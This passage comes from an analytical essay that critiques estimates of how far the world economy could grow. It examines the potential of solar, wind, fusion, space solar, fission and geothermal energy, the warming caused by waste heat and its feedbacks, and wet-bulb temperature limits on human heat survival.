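After subtracting these energy inputs, Dupont and colleagues estimate the world's solar potential at 1,098 exajoules a year, or 305,000 TWh, not counting rooftops. Nearly all of it comes from sites with an EROI of at least 5. Three-quarters comes from sites with an EROI of at least 7.5, but only 15%, about 46,000 TWh, comes from sites with at least 9. So if a modern society needed an EROI of 9, solar power could supply less than a third of the energy that the world used in 2017.

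Nobody has established the minimum energy return on investment (EROI) that a society needs. Proposed minimums range from 3 for running a transport system on oil to 15 for a society with arts and leisure, and Dupont and colleagues call such numbers highly speculative. They add that an electric economy might manage with a lower EROI because it would waste less energy. Delannoy, Court and colleagues (2024), who summarize an emerging consensus among net-energy researchers, acknowledge that the concept is simple but hard to apply. The estimate of 305,000 TWh is therefore a better guide to the limit than the estimate of 46,000 TWh.

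Net-energy estimates for wind are low too. In *Global available wind energy with physical and energy return on investment constraints*, Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart (2018) combined a limit on the energy in the lower atmosphere with a minimum EROI of 10. They found much less wind potential than previous studies had. In several countries, it was too little to support published plans to run entirely on renewables.

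Dupont's subsequent doctoral thesis, *Potential of wind and solar resources and macroeconomic implications* (2021), puts the solar potential at about twice that of wind. If the 305,000 TWh for solar still holds, the total for both is around 450,000 TWh. This falls within Hein and Rudelle's bounds, so their range looks reasonable for careful estimates, though the upper end requires very generous assumptions about available land.

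### Building and running such a system

A yearly total also doesn't show when energy is available. *Geophysical constraints on the reliability of solar and wind power worldwide* uses 39 years of hourly weather data to test whether 42 countries could meet their electricity demand from sun and wind. Even with perfect transmission and enough generation over the year, the most reliable mixes met demand in only 72–91% of hours. Adding storage for 12 hours of demand raised this to 83–94%. A society relying on these sources would have to build extra plants, store more energy or adjust its demand. Storage loses some energy, so the usable supply would be somewhat below the potential.

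Equipment also wears out. If panels last 25 years, factories that make 1 TW of panels a year can sustain at most 25 TW of them. At the Seville plant's output, those would produce about 35,000 TWh a year. Producing 200,000 TWh a year with panels alone would take nearly 6 TW of new panels every year, and 1 million TWh would take 28 TW. Heinrichs and colleagues cite a forecast that the world will add nearly 1 TW of renewable capacity a year by 2030, a little over half of it solar.

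Construction does not always speed up. AFP's *Solar, wind capacity growth slowed last year, analysis shows* (2026) reported that announcements and construction starts for wind and solar projects grew 11% in 2025, after 22% the year before. In Dupont's economic model, a full transition does not happen this century if current patterns continue, because the energy sector absorbs so much capital that it slows economic growth and then the transition. It could be complete by 2070 if energy demand stayed flat, efficiency improved substantially and people saved more. Better coordination would also help. *Global spatiotemporal optimization of photovoltaic and wind power* presents a plan for 22,821 plants in 192 countries. In that plan, coordinating storage and transmission, trading minerals and developing supply chains help reduce the average cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide from $140 to $33.

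### The accounting trap

Hein and Rudelle divide their renewable limit by the primary energy that the world used in 2017. Most of that energy was the heat content of coal, oil and gas, while solar panels and wind turbines supply electricity. If Deng's figures are in electricity, the ratio treats a kilowatt-hour from a panel as no more useful than a kilowatt-hour of heat in coal.

Deng's figures are almost certainly for electricity. Dupont and colleagues list them among estimates of solar technical potential, which researchers usually calculate by multiplying sunshine by the efficiency of converting it to electricity. De La Beaumelle and colleagues also include them in a review devoted to electricity. Biomass, which is a fuel, contributes little to the total. Units are easy to mix up in this field. Of the studies in the review, 21 reported electricity and 12 reported energy in other units,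 some as primary energy and others as final energy, the energy that reaches the customer.

If each unit of renewable electricity instead counts as the 2.5 units of fuel it could replace in a fossil-fuel plant, the two renewable-only ceilings rise from 1.3 and 14 times the 2017 economy to about 5 and 53 times.

However, the right multiplier varies by use. In a motor, one unit of electricity can replace several units of gasoline, since an engine wastes most of its fuel as heat. An electric furnace saves little, because burning fuel already turns most of its energy into heat. Making synthetic jet fuel loses energy, so a unit of electricity replaces less than one unit of oil. Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues, who planned how 139 countries could run entirely on wind, water and sunlight, calculated that electrifying everything would cut power requirements by 42.5%. On average, one unit of electricity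 would then replace about 1.7 units of today's mix, some of which is already electricity. With this multiplier, the ceilings are about 3 and 31.

The calculation also counts some efficiency gains twice. The exponent of 1.48 already implies that each unit of energy yields more GDP as energy use grows, and part of that gain would come from replacing engines and boilers with more efficient electric machines. This hardly affects the lower ceiling, where energy use grows little, but it makes 53 look too high.

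Projected electricity demand provides an independent check on the lower ceiling. pv magazine's *Solar and wind take over global power growth in 2025* (2026) projects that demand in advanced economies will rise from 5–12 to 20–30 MWh per person a year as they electrify vehicles, industry and fuel production. A supply of 200,000 TWh a year would give ten billion people 20 MWh each. If each also produced $50,000 a year, as people in many rich countries do, world GDP would be $500 trillion, more than four times its 2025 level. This is much more consistent with a ceiling of about 5 than with one of 1.3.

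### Fusion

Hein and Rudelle's ceilings in the hundreds or thousands depend on a new carbon-neutral energy source with no practical fuel limit. They consider two candidates, nuclear fusion and solar power satellites, neither of which supplies commercial electricity yet.

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to produce 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is also an experiment and will not generate electricity. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, it would start running on full fusion fuel in 2039.

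If engineers make fusion work and a typical plant produces 2.5 GW of heat and 1 GW of electricity, matching the world's primary energy use in 2017 would take about 7,400 plants. Building them over 50 years would mean about 150 a year, which is a huge program but an imaginable one. The highest of Hein and Rudelle's ceilings, with energy use about 417 times its 2017 level, would need 3 million plants, or one for every 50 square kilometers of land. If each lasted 50 years, builders would have to replace 60,000 a year.

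Fuel supply would also matter at this scale. The easiest fusion reaction combines two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Seawater contains plenty of deuterium, but tritium is radioactive, decays within decades and barely exists in nature. A 1 GW plant would burn more than 100 kilograms of tritium a year, several times the world's civilian stock, so each plant would have to make its own supply from lithium, plus a little extra to start the next plant. Some designs also use hundreds of tonnes of beryllium to help produce the tritium. The world's mines produce only a few hundred tonnes of beryllium a year, but lead could be used instead.

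The table compares lithium with uranium, the fuel of today's nuclear reactors. It assumes that known deposits hold about 100 million tonnes of lithium and 8 million tonnes of uranium, and that seawater holds about 230 billion tonnes of lithium and 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium. For lithium, it counts only the isotope that breeds tritium most easily.

| Fuel | Heat it could release (TWh) | Duration at 2017 energy use | Duration at 417 times that |
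|---|---|---|---|
| Mined uranium, ordinary reactors | 1 million | 6 years | 6 days |
| Mined uranium, breeder reactors | 180 million | 1,100 years | 3 years |
| Mined lithium, fusion | 650 million | 4,000 years | 10 years |
| Uranium from seawater, breeder reactors | 100 billion | 600,000 years | 1,500 years |
| Lithium from seawater, fusion | 1.5 trillion | 9 million years | 22,000 years |

Fusion fuel is therefore practically unlimited at today's energy use. At the highest ceiling, it is unlimited only if people can extract lithium from seawater on an enormous scale, or if reactors can run on deuterium alone, which is much harder.

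### Solar power from space

A satellite in a high orbit would get almost uninterrupted sunlight at 1,365 watts per square meter. It could convert the sunlight to electricity and beam the energy as microwaves to a receiver on the ground, which would turn it back into electricity. In 2023, a California Institute of Technology satellite transmitted power wirelessly in orbit and sent a detectable signal to Earth. The test showed that the principle works, but the amount of power was tiny.

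If 10% of the sunlight ended up as electricity on the ground, each square meter of panel would supply about 137 watts, about 18 times as much as a square meter of land at the Seville plant. If each unit of electricity replaced 2.5 units of fuel, replacing the world's 2017 primary energy would take 54,000 square kilometers of panels. At one kilogram per square meter, the panels would weigh 54 million tonnes. Launching them on rockets that carry 100 tonnes each would take about 30 launches a day for 50 years, not counting replacements. Making the satellites from material on the Moon would avoid most of these launches, but it would first require building an industry there.

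Hein and Rudelle see no obvious limit on how much energy satellites could beam down, since space has practically endless room for panels, but the receivers would take up area on Earth. A NASA design from the late 1970s would have delivered 5 GW to a receiver covering about 100 square kilometers, or 50 watts per square meter. At this intensity, supplying enough energy to reach the highest ceiling would require receivers covering an area equal to all the world's land. The receivers could float at sea, and crops could grow under those on land because most sunlight would pass through. A stronger beam would need less area but raise more safety concerns.

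One advantage of satellites over fusion is that they could supply more useful energy under the same limit on warming. A fusion plant releases about 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while satellite power would add little heat beyond the electricity itself and the losses at the receiver. Hein and Rudelle's formula does not include this difference.

### Where fission and deep geothermal belong

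Nuclear fission splits uranium atoms and emits no carbon dioxide in operation. Hein and Rudelle call it the main option besides fossil fuels for producing energy at scale, and think pressure to cut emissions could revive construction. But they set all heat-adding energy to zero in their cases without a new source, so the figures of 1.3 and 14 exclude even today's reactors. The omission is small at present. According to pv magazine, nuclear generation and capacity hardly grew in 2025 after subtracting retired plants.

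Ordinary reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium, so limited fuel would keep fission a modest addition to renewables. Breeder reactors turn most of the remaining uranium into fuel. If they became cheap, they could supply many times the world's current energy use, and with uranium from seawater they would fit Hein and Rudelle's definition of a new source about as well as fusion does. Engineers have built and run several breeders, so the main doubts are about cost, safety and weapons rather than whether they can work.

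Geothermal power uses heat from underground. Conventional plants need hot, permeable rock within about 3 kilometers of the surface, which few places have. Enhanced geothermal systems fracture rock up to 10 kilometers deep so water can flow through it, and could work almost anywhere. This difference explains most of the gap between the lowest and highest geothermal estimates in the earlier table.

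The highest estimate for deep geothermal, 1.59 million TWh of electricity a year, cannot be sustained permanently. About 47 TW of heat flows out of the Earth's interior, or 410,000 TWh a year, and power plants can convert only part of it to electricity. Producing more than this flow can supply drains heat stored in the rock faster than it returns. The store is very large, so deep geothermal could add substantially to the energy supply for a long time. Geothermal plants produced only about 100 TWh of electricity in 2020. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* forecasts that yearly geothermal additions in 2030 will be triple those of 2024.

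### Treating a new source as available or not

Hein and Rudelle assume that new carbon-neutral sources supply either no energy or as much as the warming limit allows. They do this because they want to explore extreme cases and consider it well beyond the scope of their study to judge whether fusion or satellites will work.

This is reasonable for finding the ends of the range, but it leaves out the cases in between. The table shows the results of their formula when new sources supply an intermediate amount of energy, without the 2.5 multiplier for renewable electricity.

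| Energy from new sources, relative to 2017 world use | 1 GW fusion plants needed | Ceiling with 200,000 TWh of renewables | Ceiling with 1 million TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 1 times | 7,400 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 times | 74,000 | 33 | 57 |
| 100 times | 740,000 | 860 | 930 |

If renewables reached a million TWh, adding 7,400 fusion plants would raise the ceiling only from 14 to 17. Building that many plants would be an energy breakthrough by any ordinary standard, but the ceiling would still be much closer to its level without fusion than to the thousands.

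Cost is missing as well. A source that works can still supply little energy if another source is cheaper. If fusion electricity cost twice as much as solar power with storage, companies would build fusion plants mainly where sunlight or land was scarce. They would build more as the good solar sites ran out, so the energy supply would grow gradually, at rising prices, instead of jumping to the warming limit.

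Renewables and new sources are also less distinct than the formula implies. Hein and Rudelle's upper bound uses only 0.1% of the sunlight that the Earth doesn't reflect, and floating panels could extend solar power over the oceans without a breakthrough in physics. A society that wanted 10 million TWh a year might find it easier to cover part of the sea with panels than to build several hundred thousand fusion plants, although dark panels on that scale would warm the planet too.

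## Calculating how much waste heat the planet can take

If fusion or power from space became practical, people could produce more energy than the Earth can shed without overheating. Hein and Rudelle calculate this limit with a linear rule, in which each extra unit of waste heat causes the same amount of warming. The rule agrees well with basic physics, but it leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice. Including them could lower the two high ceilings by about 70%.

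### Which energy sources add heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) note in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* that this includes 99.9% of the light from an LED lamp.

This heat is extra only if the energy would otherwise have stayed in storage or missed the planet. Wind and hydropower add no extra heat, because the wind would otherwise lose its energy to friction with trees and hills, and falling water would warm the riverbed. Burning coal and oil does add heat, because it releases within a few centuries solar energy that plants collected over millions of years. Geothermal heat is only partly extra, since some of it reaches the surface anyway, but deep drilling brings it up much faster.

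*Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018) compared energy sources by the heat they add for each unit of electricity people use.

| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, fission, deep geothermal | About 3 |
| Solar panels in the Sahara | 0.66 |
| Solar panels on the sea | Close to 0 |
| Wind, hydropower, tides | About 0 |

At about 2.5, fusion plants would be near the top of the table.

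### Deriving the warming from the energy balance

The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared to space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. If people add heat, the surface warms until the extra radiation carries the extra heat away. Balbi and Lingam write the balance as

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = τ × σ × T⁴

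where T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant and τ represents the greenhouse effect. At present τ is about 0.61, meaning that 61% of the surface's radiation effectively escapes to space. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square meter, and its surface averages about 288 K (15°C). With these values, the warming from waste heat of Q watts per square meter is

warming = 288 K × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

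One watt per square meter is 0.42% of the absorbed sunlight. Because the heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the temperature has to rise by only a quarter of this percentage to restore the balance. That is 0.105% of 288 K, or 0.3 K. Today's waste heat, about 0.04 watts per square meter, therefore causes about 0.012 K of warming, the same as Hein and Rudelle's estimate.

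The relation between added heat and warming is close to a straight line for the first few degrees. Warming of 7 K takes 24 watts per square meter by the full formula, and 23 by a linear rule of 0.3 K for each watt per square meter. A linear rule with the right slope is accurate enough for the temperatures that matter to the ceiling.

### Murphy's 400 years to boiling

Murphy used a similar balance to calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. He assumed energy use would grow 2.3% a year from 2000, or tenfold per century. He found the temperature at which the planet would radiate away both the absorbed sunlight and the waste heat, and added a fixed 33 K for the greenhouse effect. The surface reaches 373 K in just over 400 years. By then, waste heat is about 520 watts per square meter, more than twice the absorbed sunlight.

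By Balbi and Lingam's formula, boiling takes only about 430 watts of waste heat per square meter, because the greenhouse effect amplifies the warming from waste heat too. At 2.3% growth, this lower threshold moves the boiling date by only about eight years. Even if 90% of the waste heat disappeared, growth would replace it in about a century.

The growth rate matters much more. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, describes a calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith that the oceans would boil in 67 years if demand grew 15% a year, as AI's electricity use recently has. Demand would grow about 22,000-fold in that time. The result holds only if the world's entire energy use grows this fast, and AI accounted for just 1.5% of electricity use in 2024.

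Murphy uses the calculation to show how absurd it is to extrapolate past growth, not to predict that the Earth will boil. That growth depended on a rising population and on fossil fuels, and it has weakened over the past 50 years. He adds that waste heat is not a bigger problem than carbon dioxide, and that the economy will probably never grow enough to make it a real concern. In his most optimistic case, energy use levels off at what renewables can supply.

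Boiling is also far too high a limit, and Abbot and Malani's dates have the same problem. According to Balbi and Lingam, the planet could begin to lose its water to space at a surface temperature of about 330 K, and people would be in serious danger at much lower temperatures. A useful estimate needs a limit of a few degrees of warming.

### Hein and Rudelle's linear rule

Hein and Rudelle took their rule from Knox (1999), in *Physical aspects of the greenhouse effect and global warming*:

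warming = C × (waste heat ÷ sunlight reaching the Earth)

C is 114 K, so waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight would warm the surface by 1.14 K.

To get this number, Knox treated the Earth as two layers, a surface and an atmosphere. The atmosphere lets most visible light through but absorbs 89% of the infrared from the surface. It radiates heat equally upward and downward, so some returns to the surface. Knox adjusted the layers' reflection and absorption until the surface was at 288 K and the atmosphere at about 246 K, close to their real temperatures. He then added a little heat at the surface and calculated how much the surface warmed.

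Knox revisited a warning by Rose, an earlier author who treated the Earth as a black ball without an atmosphere. Rose proposed an "absolute upper limit" on waste heat of 1% of sunlight, or roughly 1 K of warming. Hein and Rudelle's highest ceiling allows more than four times as much.

With sunlight averaging 341 watts per square meter, a C of 114 K means 0.33 K of warming per watt per square meter. Balbi and Lingam's balance gives 0.30 K, equivalent to a C of about 103 K. The values differ slightly because of different assumptions about how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much the atmosphere absorbs.

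If the economy can tolerate 7 K of warming and greenhouse gases have already caused 5 K, for example, 2 K remains for waste heat. Dividing this by 114 K gives a waste heat limit of 1.75% of sunlight, or about 26 million TWh a year. Adding 200,000 TWh of renewables gives about 165 times the energy that the world used in 2017. On the energy-GDP curve, that corresponds to a maximum economy 1,784 times the size of 2017's.

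Waste heat of 26 million TWh a year averages 6 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. That is 150 times today's waste heat and more than twice the 2.7 watts per square meter that greenhouse gases now add. Hein and Rudelle expect those 6 watts to cause only 2 K of warming, which may be too low given how much they exceed the greenhouse gas figure.

They acknowledge that their simplifications make C low, and they test three higher values from Knox: 122, 126 and 154 K. Knox got these by including the heat that leaves the surface through rising warm air and evaporation. At 154 K, the ceilings fall from 1,784 to 1,148 and from 7,003 to 4,523.

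This test is less informative than it looks. The version with 154 K has an average surface temperature of 269 K, or −4°C, so it doesn't describe the present Earth. In all four versions, Knox also holds the properties of the surface and the atmosphere fixed as the planet warms. He states that the prediction is rigorous only under this condition.

### Whether waste heat triggers climate feedbacks

On the real Earth, those properties change as the planet warms. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. Warming from any source, including waste heat, triggers these feedbacks.

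Climate scientists summarize the combined effect of feedbacks as the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. A common central estimate is 3 K. A doubling adds about 3.7 to 3.9 watts per square meter, so each additional watt per square meter eventually causes about 0.8 K of warming, well over twice what Hein and Rudelle assume. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, C is about 260 K using 3.9 watts per square meter for a doubling, or 277 K using 3.7.

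Using 114 K is also inconsistent with the rest of the formula. Hein and Rudelle take their 2 to 5 K of greenhouse warming from climate projections that include feedbacks, but calculate the warming from waste heat without feedbacks. With feedbacks, the 6 watts per square meter in the example would eventually warm the planet by nearly 5 K instead of 2 K.

Climate models can test whether waste heat triggers feedbacks. Flanner and colleagues added waste heat to a global model, concentrating it where people live. In a scenario for 2100, with waste heat averaging 0.19 watts per square meter globally, they found continental-scale warming of 0.4–0.9°C. They found no significant continental-scale warming with 2005 or 2040 levels of waste heat.

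Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against this work. For the continental United States and western Europe, which receive about 1.2 watts per square meter in the 2100 scenario, the formula gives 0.36 K and the simulations gave 0.44–0.54 K. They call this good agreement, and it is for such a simple formula. But the simulated warming is 20–50% higher, even though winds carry some of the heat out of these regions. Feedbacks would produce such a gap, although a regional comparison can't establish that they caused it.

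Steiglechner's results are more useful here because they cover the whole planet. He used CLIMBER-3α, a model with a simplified atmosphere, a full ocean and sea ice. In his simulation, waste heat grew 2% a year and reached 0.20 watts per square meter by 2100. The loss of reflective ice and snow added 0.11, while the ocean took up 0.08. Net warming was 0.086 K.

Over the whole simulation, each watt per square meter of waste heat caused 0.41–0.47 K of warming, compared with 0.31 K in Steiglechner's simplest model, which has no feedbacks. He notes that carbon dioxide has a similar effect while its concentration is still rising, about 0.48 K per watt per square meter. So waste heat seems to trigger much the same feedbacks as carbon dioxide.

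These figures understate the eventual warming because the ocean takes a long time to heat up. When Steiglechner stopped the growth at 0.36 watts per square meter and continued the simulation for 120 years, the warming reached 0.188 K and was still rising slightly. That is 0.52 K per watt per square meter, or a C of about 178 K. The table shows how these values affect the two high ceilings, with the rest of Hein and Rudelle's formula unchanged.

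| Basis for C | C | Ceiling with 2 K of headroom | Ceiling with 5 K of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balbi and Lingam's balance, no feedbacks | 103 K | 2,070 | 8,120 |
| Knox's standard model | 114 K | 1,784 | 7,003 |
| Knox's highest variant | 154 K | 1,148 | 4,523 |
| Steiglechner's simulation after 120 years of constant heat | 178 K | 930 | 3,670 |
| 3 K per doubling of carbon dioxide | 260 K | 530 | 2,100 |

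The last row is probably the best guide, since an economy at its ceiling would keep releasing the same heat for centuries, giving the ocean time to warm fully. Ceilings of 530 and 2,100 are still far above the 1.3 and 14 that Hein and Rudelle calculate for an economy without a new energy source.

The formula also assumes that total warming is the sum of greenhouse warming and waste-heat warming. In CLIMBER-3α, the two together caused slightly less warming than the sum of their separate effects. In a simpler model of Steiglechner's, 50% more carbon dioxide alone caused 2.3 K of warming and a tenfold increase in waste heat alone caused 0.3 K, but the combination caused 3.3 K because it melted nearly all the northern ice. Steiglechner describes this model as relatively unstable, so the result may be exaggerated. But it shows how waste heat could push an already warm planet past a threshold,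 a possibility that Hein and Rudelle rule out by assumption.

These simulations all cover waste heat up to roughly ten times today's level. The high ceilings correspond to energy use 165 to 417 times that of 2017, so applying the same slope to them is a large extrapolation.

### Where people release the heat

The linear rule also averages waste heat over the whole planet, including the oceans, but people release most of it in a few places. In 2005 the global average was 0.028 watts per square meter, while western Europe averaged 0.68 and the Netherlands 4.2. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* puts waste heat in the United States and western Europe at up to 40% of the local heating from carbon dioxide.

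If global waste heat rose to an average of 6 watts per square meter and its geographic pattern stayed the same, western Europe would release about 145 watts per square meter. Steiglechner tested a smaller concentration, about 74 watts per square meter, by putting all the waste heat of his 2100 scenario into one large area of Europe. That area warmed by 2.2 K, while the world as a whole warmed by less than 0.1 K. Winds spread the heat well, but industrial regions would still warm much more than the global average. To use the full global allowance, people would probably have to move much of their energy use away from where they live.

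Where heat is released also affects the global average temperature. The same amount of heat warmed the world by 0.095 K when Steiglechner released it in Europe and by 0.077 K when he released it in Australia. Heat released farther from the equator generally had a larger effect.

### Solar panels that are darker than the ground

Panels that are darker than the ground add some heat, although Hein and Rudelle count none. For this effect, Balbi and Lingam derive

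added heat ÷ captured power = (A − Aₚ) ÷ (1 − Aₚ)

where A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Aₚ is the share that the panel reflects. A perfectly black panel adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power it captures. A panel that reflects 10% adds 0.22.

The formula gives a lower bound because it treats all the light a panel absorbs as usable power. If the panel turns only a fifth of that light into electricity, the heat per unit of electricity is five times as large, or about 1.1 units for the panel that reflects 10%. But clouds cause much of the Earth's reflection, and panels on the ground don't change that. Steiglechner allows for both effects in his figure of 0.66 for the Sahara, where the sand is unusually bright. He assumes that the panels are 30% efficient. If they were 20% efficient, the figure would be about 1.

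Knox was more pessimistic. He considered a hundredfold increase in energy use, which would cause 0.72 K of warming if the energy came from conventional sources. Supplying it from solar cells on desert sand would cause 0.61 K, cancelling more than 80% of the benefit of switching. But Knox tripled the area of the cells to allow for night, even though his figure for sunlight was already an average over day and night. Without the tripling, the cells would cancel less than 30% of the benefit, which is close to what Steiglechner's figures imply.

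At the scale of Hein and Rudelle's renewable limits, the effect is small. If Saharan panels supplied the entire upper limit of 1 million TWh a year, they would add about 0.15 watts per square meter. This would warm the planet by 0.05 K with a C of 114 K, or by 0.11 K with a C of 260 K. Ten times as much solar power with the same effect per unit would cause about 1.1 K of warming with feedbacks, a large part of the headroom. But at the density of today's solar plants, that would take roughly all the land on Earth, so most of the panels would have to float on the sea, where they would cause much less warming because the water is already dark.

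## Using heat stress to set a temperature limit

Hein and Rudelle based their 7 K warming limit mainly on research into how much heat the human body can survive. Later studies have revised the estimates of both this heat limit and how soon the hottest regions will exceed it. Inferring an end to world economic growth from either estimate takes several more steps.

### How a body loses heat

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. Some passes directly to cooler surroundings, and evaporating sweat carries away more. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body gains heat from the air, and sweating has to remove that heat too.

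Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, and the wet-bulb temperature accounts for this. It is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in that air. In saturated air it equals the ordinary air temperature, but in dry air it can be far lower. During a 2023 heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, the air reached 46.7°C but the wet-bulb temperature peaked at 24.3°C, according to the University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026).

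*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) uses wet-bulb temperature to derive an upper limit on the heat stress people can survive. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin normally stays at 35°C or below so that heat can flow outward. Sweat and wind cannot cool the skin below the wet-bulb temperature. If that temperature stays above 35°C, the skin and core warm until the core reaches a lethal 42–43°C. A 70 kg body that could shed no heat would warm by about 1.5°C an hour and reach that range in three or four hours.

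Sherwood and Huber put the limit for a six-hour peak at 35°C wet-bulb, give or take a degree or two. They meant this as a best case, for someone who is naked, resting, soaked with water, out of the sun and in gale-force wind.

### Where the 7 K comes from

Between 1999 and 2008, wet-bulb temperatures never passed 31°C anywhere in Sherwood and Huber's data. Hot, humid air tends to rise and form storms, which cool the air near the ground. The most common yearly peak was 26–27°C. A rise of 5°C would push the worst places past 35°C, and a rise of 8.5°C would bring the most common peak to that level.

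In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, these peaks rose by only 0.75°C for each kelvin of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than higher latitudes. The first regions would cross the limit when their peaks had risen by 5°C, at about 7 K of global warming (5 / 0.75 = 6.7). A rise of 8.5°C would take about 11.3 K (8.5 / 0.75), and Sherwood and Huber concluded that 11–12 K would make the places where most people now live intolerable.

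Hein and Rudelle adopt the 7 K limit but count warming from pre-industrial times, whereas Sherwood and Huber appear to count from 1999–2008, when the world was already about 0.8 K warmer. The equivalent limit on Hein and Rudelle's scale would therefore be nearly 8 K. If greenhouse gases had caused 5 K of warming, this correction would leave room for 2.8 K of further warming instead of 2 K and raise the GDP ceiling from 1,784 to about 2,900 times the 2017 economy.

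Newer climate models make a bigger difference, in the other direction. Sherwood and Huber's model had a simplified ocean. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that later studies with more complete models found that parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia could reach 35°C wet-bulb at 3–4 K of global warming. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* notes that weather stations there have already recorded brief episodes close to 35°C and occasionally above it. So even if 35°C is the right limit for the human body, the first regions would probably cross it at less than 7 K of warming.

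### Testing the limit on people

In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) tested Sherwood and Huber's theoretical limit at Pennsylvania State University. Young adults in T-shirts and shorts swallowed capsules that transmitted their core temperature, then pedaled in a heated chamber with an effort similar to everyday activity. After the participants had warmed up for half an hour, the researchers raised the chamber's temperature or humidity every five minutes until core temperature began to climb steadily. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of 30–31°C in humid air and 25–28°C in hot, dry air.

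Vecellio, Huber and Kenney (2024), in *Why not 35°C?*, give several reasons for the gap. The volunteers' skin warmed to 36–38.5°C instead of staying at 35°C, which made it harder for heat to leave the core. They could produce only a limited amount of sweat, and clothing slowed its evaporation. The volunteers also lived in a mild climate, so people used to extreme heat might tolerate more.

The five-minute steps may make the limit look too low, because a body takes hours to settle at a new temperature. In *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 26 young adults at 42°C. In one trial they raised the humidity every five minutes, and in another they waited four hours and then raised it hourly. The slow method gave limits about 3.5°C higher, which closely matched those from long exposures to fixed conditions. Adding 3.5°C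 to the Penn State result for humid air gives about 34°C, which is nearly the theoretical limit.

However, *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) supports the stepped method. The researchers used it to estimate the limits of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3°C, and then kept each person slightly above or below that limit for up to nine hours. At 33.7°C, core temperature rose continuously and would have led to heatstroke within ten hours. Many volunteers could not finish, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. At 30.9°C, core temperature also rose, but so slowly that heatstroke would have taken more than a day. A cool night could interrupt such a slow rise, although Sherwood and Huber found that wet-bulb temperatures in extreme episodes usually fall by only 2–3°C overnight.

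The dispute is mostly about humid heat. In dry heat, people can be unable to sweat enough to stay cool even at wet-bulb temperatures well below those that look dangerous, and this result does not depend on stepped experiments. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2024) used a US Army computer model to find the conditions in which a barely active person's core temperature would stay below about 38°C for six hours. The limit was a wet-bulb temperature of about 33°C in very humid air, but only about 21°C in very dry air at 50°C.

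A core temperature of 38°C is also well below a lethal one. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, calculate that 35°C wet-bulb lies between the limit for keeping a healthy core temperature and the limit for survival. Three of the four heat-exchange models compared in *HomoTherm* give a survival limit above 37°C wet-bulb, partly because a hotter body can shed heat into hotter air. These models describe healthy bodies, but many people are old or ill.

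Survival in a heatwave depends heavily on age and sun exposure. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) applied a model of human heat limits to six past heatwaves, all with wet-bulb temperatures below 31°C. According to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026), all six included periods when six hours in full sun would have killed people over 65. In Phoenix and in Larkana, Pakistan, shade would not have saved them. The Larkana heatwave also included a period that would have killed young adults in full sun.

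Heat also kills people in milder conditions. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C during the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves. According to *The physiology of survival*, most heat deaths probably occur while the body can still keep its temperature stable, because staying cool strains the body. No single wet-bulb temperature therefore marks the point where heat becomes deadly.

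### Where people will face such heat

*Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023), by Vecellio and three colleagues, applied the lower Penn State limits to climate projections. The table shows where heat first becomes too great for young, healthy adults to keep a stable body temperature during light activity. It includes later details from Vecellio, Huber and Kenney.

| Global warming | Regions where heat begins to exceed the limits |
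|---|---|
| 1.5 K | Parts of the Middle East and the Indus Valley, briefly |
| 2 K | Eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa, briefly but more widely |
| 3 K | North and South America, especially the US Midwest |
| 4 K | Australia |

More recent estimates also point to widespread exposure at low levels of warming. A 2025 review, covered in Science News' *Just a small rise in global temperatures could be deadly*, estimated that roughly a billion hectares of land could experience hazardous heat at 2 K of warming, about the area of the United States and three times the area at risk now. Chuphal and colleagues (2026), covered in Eos' *Unbearable heat for hundreds of millions*, project that more than a billion people will face dangerous combinations of heat and humidity during India's monsoon season.

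If Wang and colleagues are right about the pace of the stepped laboratory test, regions will cross the true limits in humid heat later than these projections suggest. With limits 3.5°C higher and 0.75°C of wet-bulb warming per kelvin of global warming, regions would cross them after a further 4 to 5 K of global warming, which could take a century or more.

### How heat reduces work

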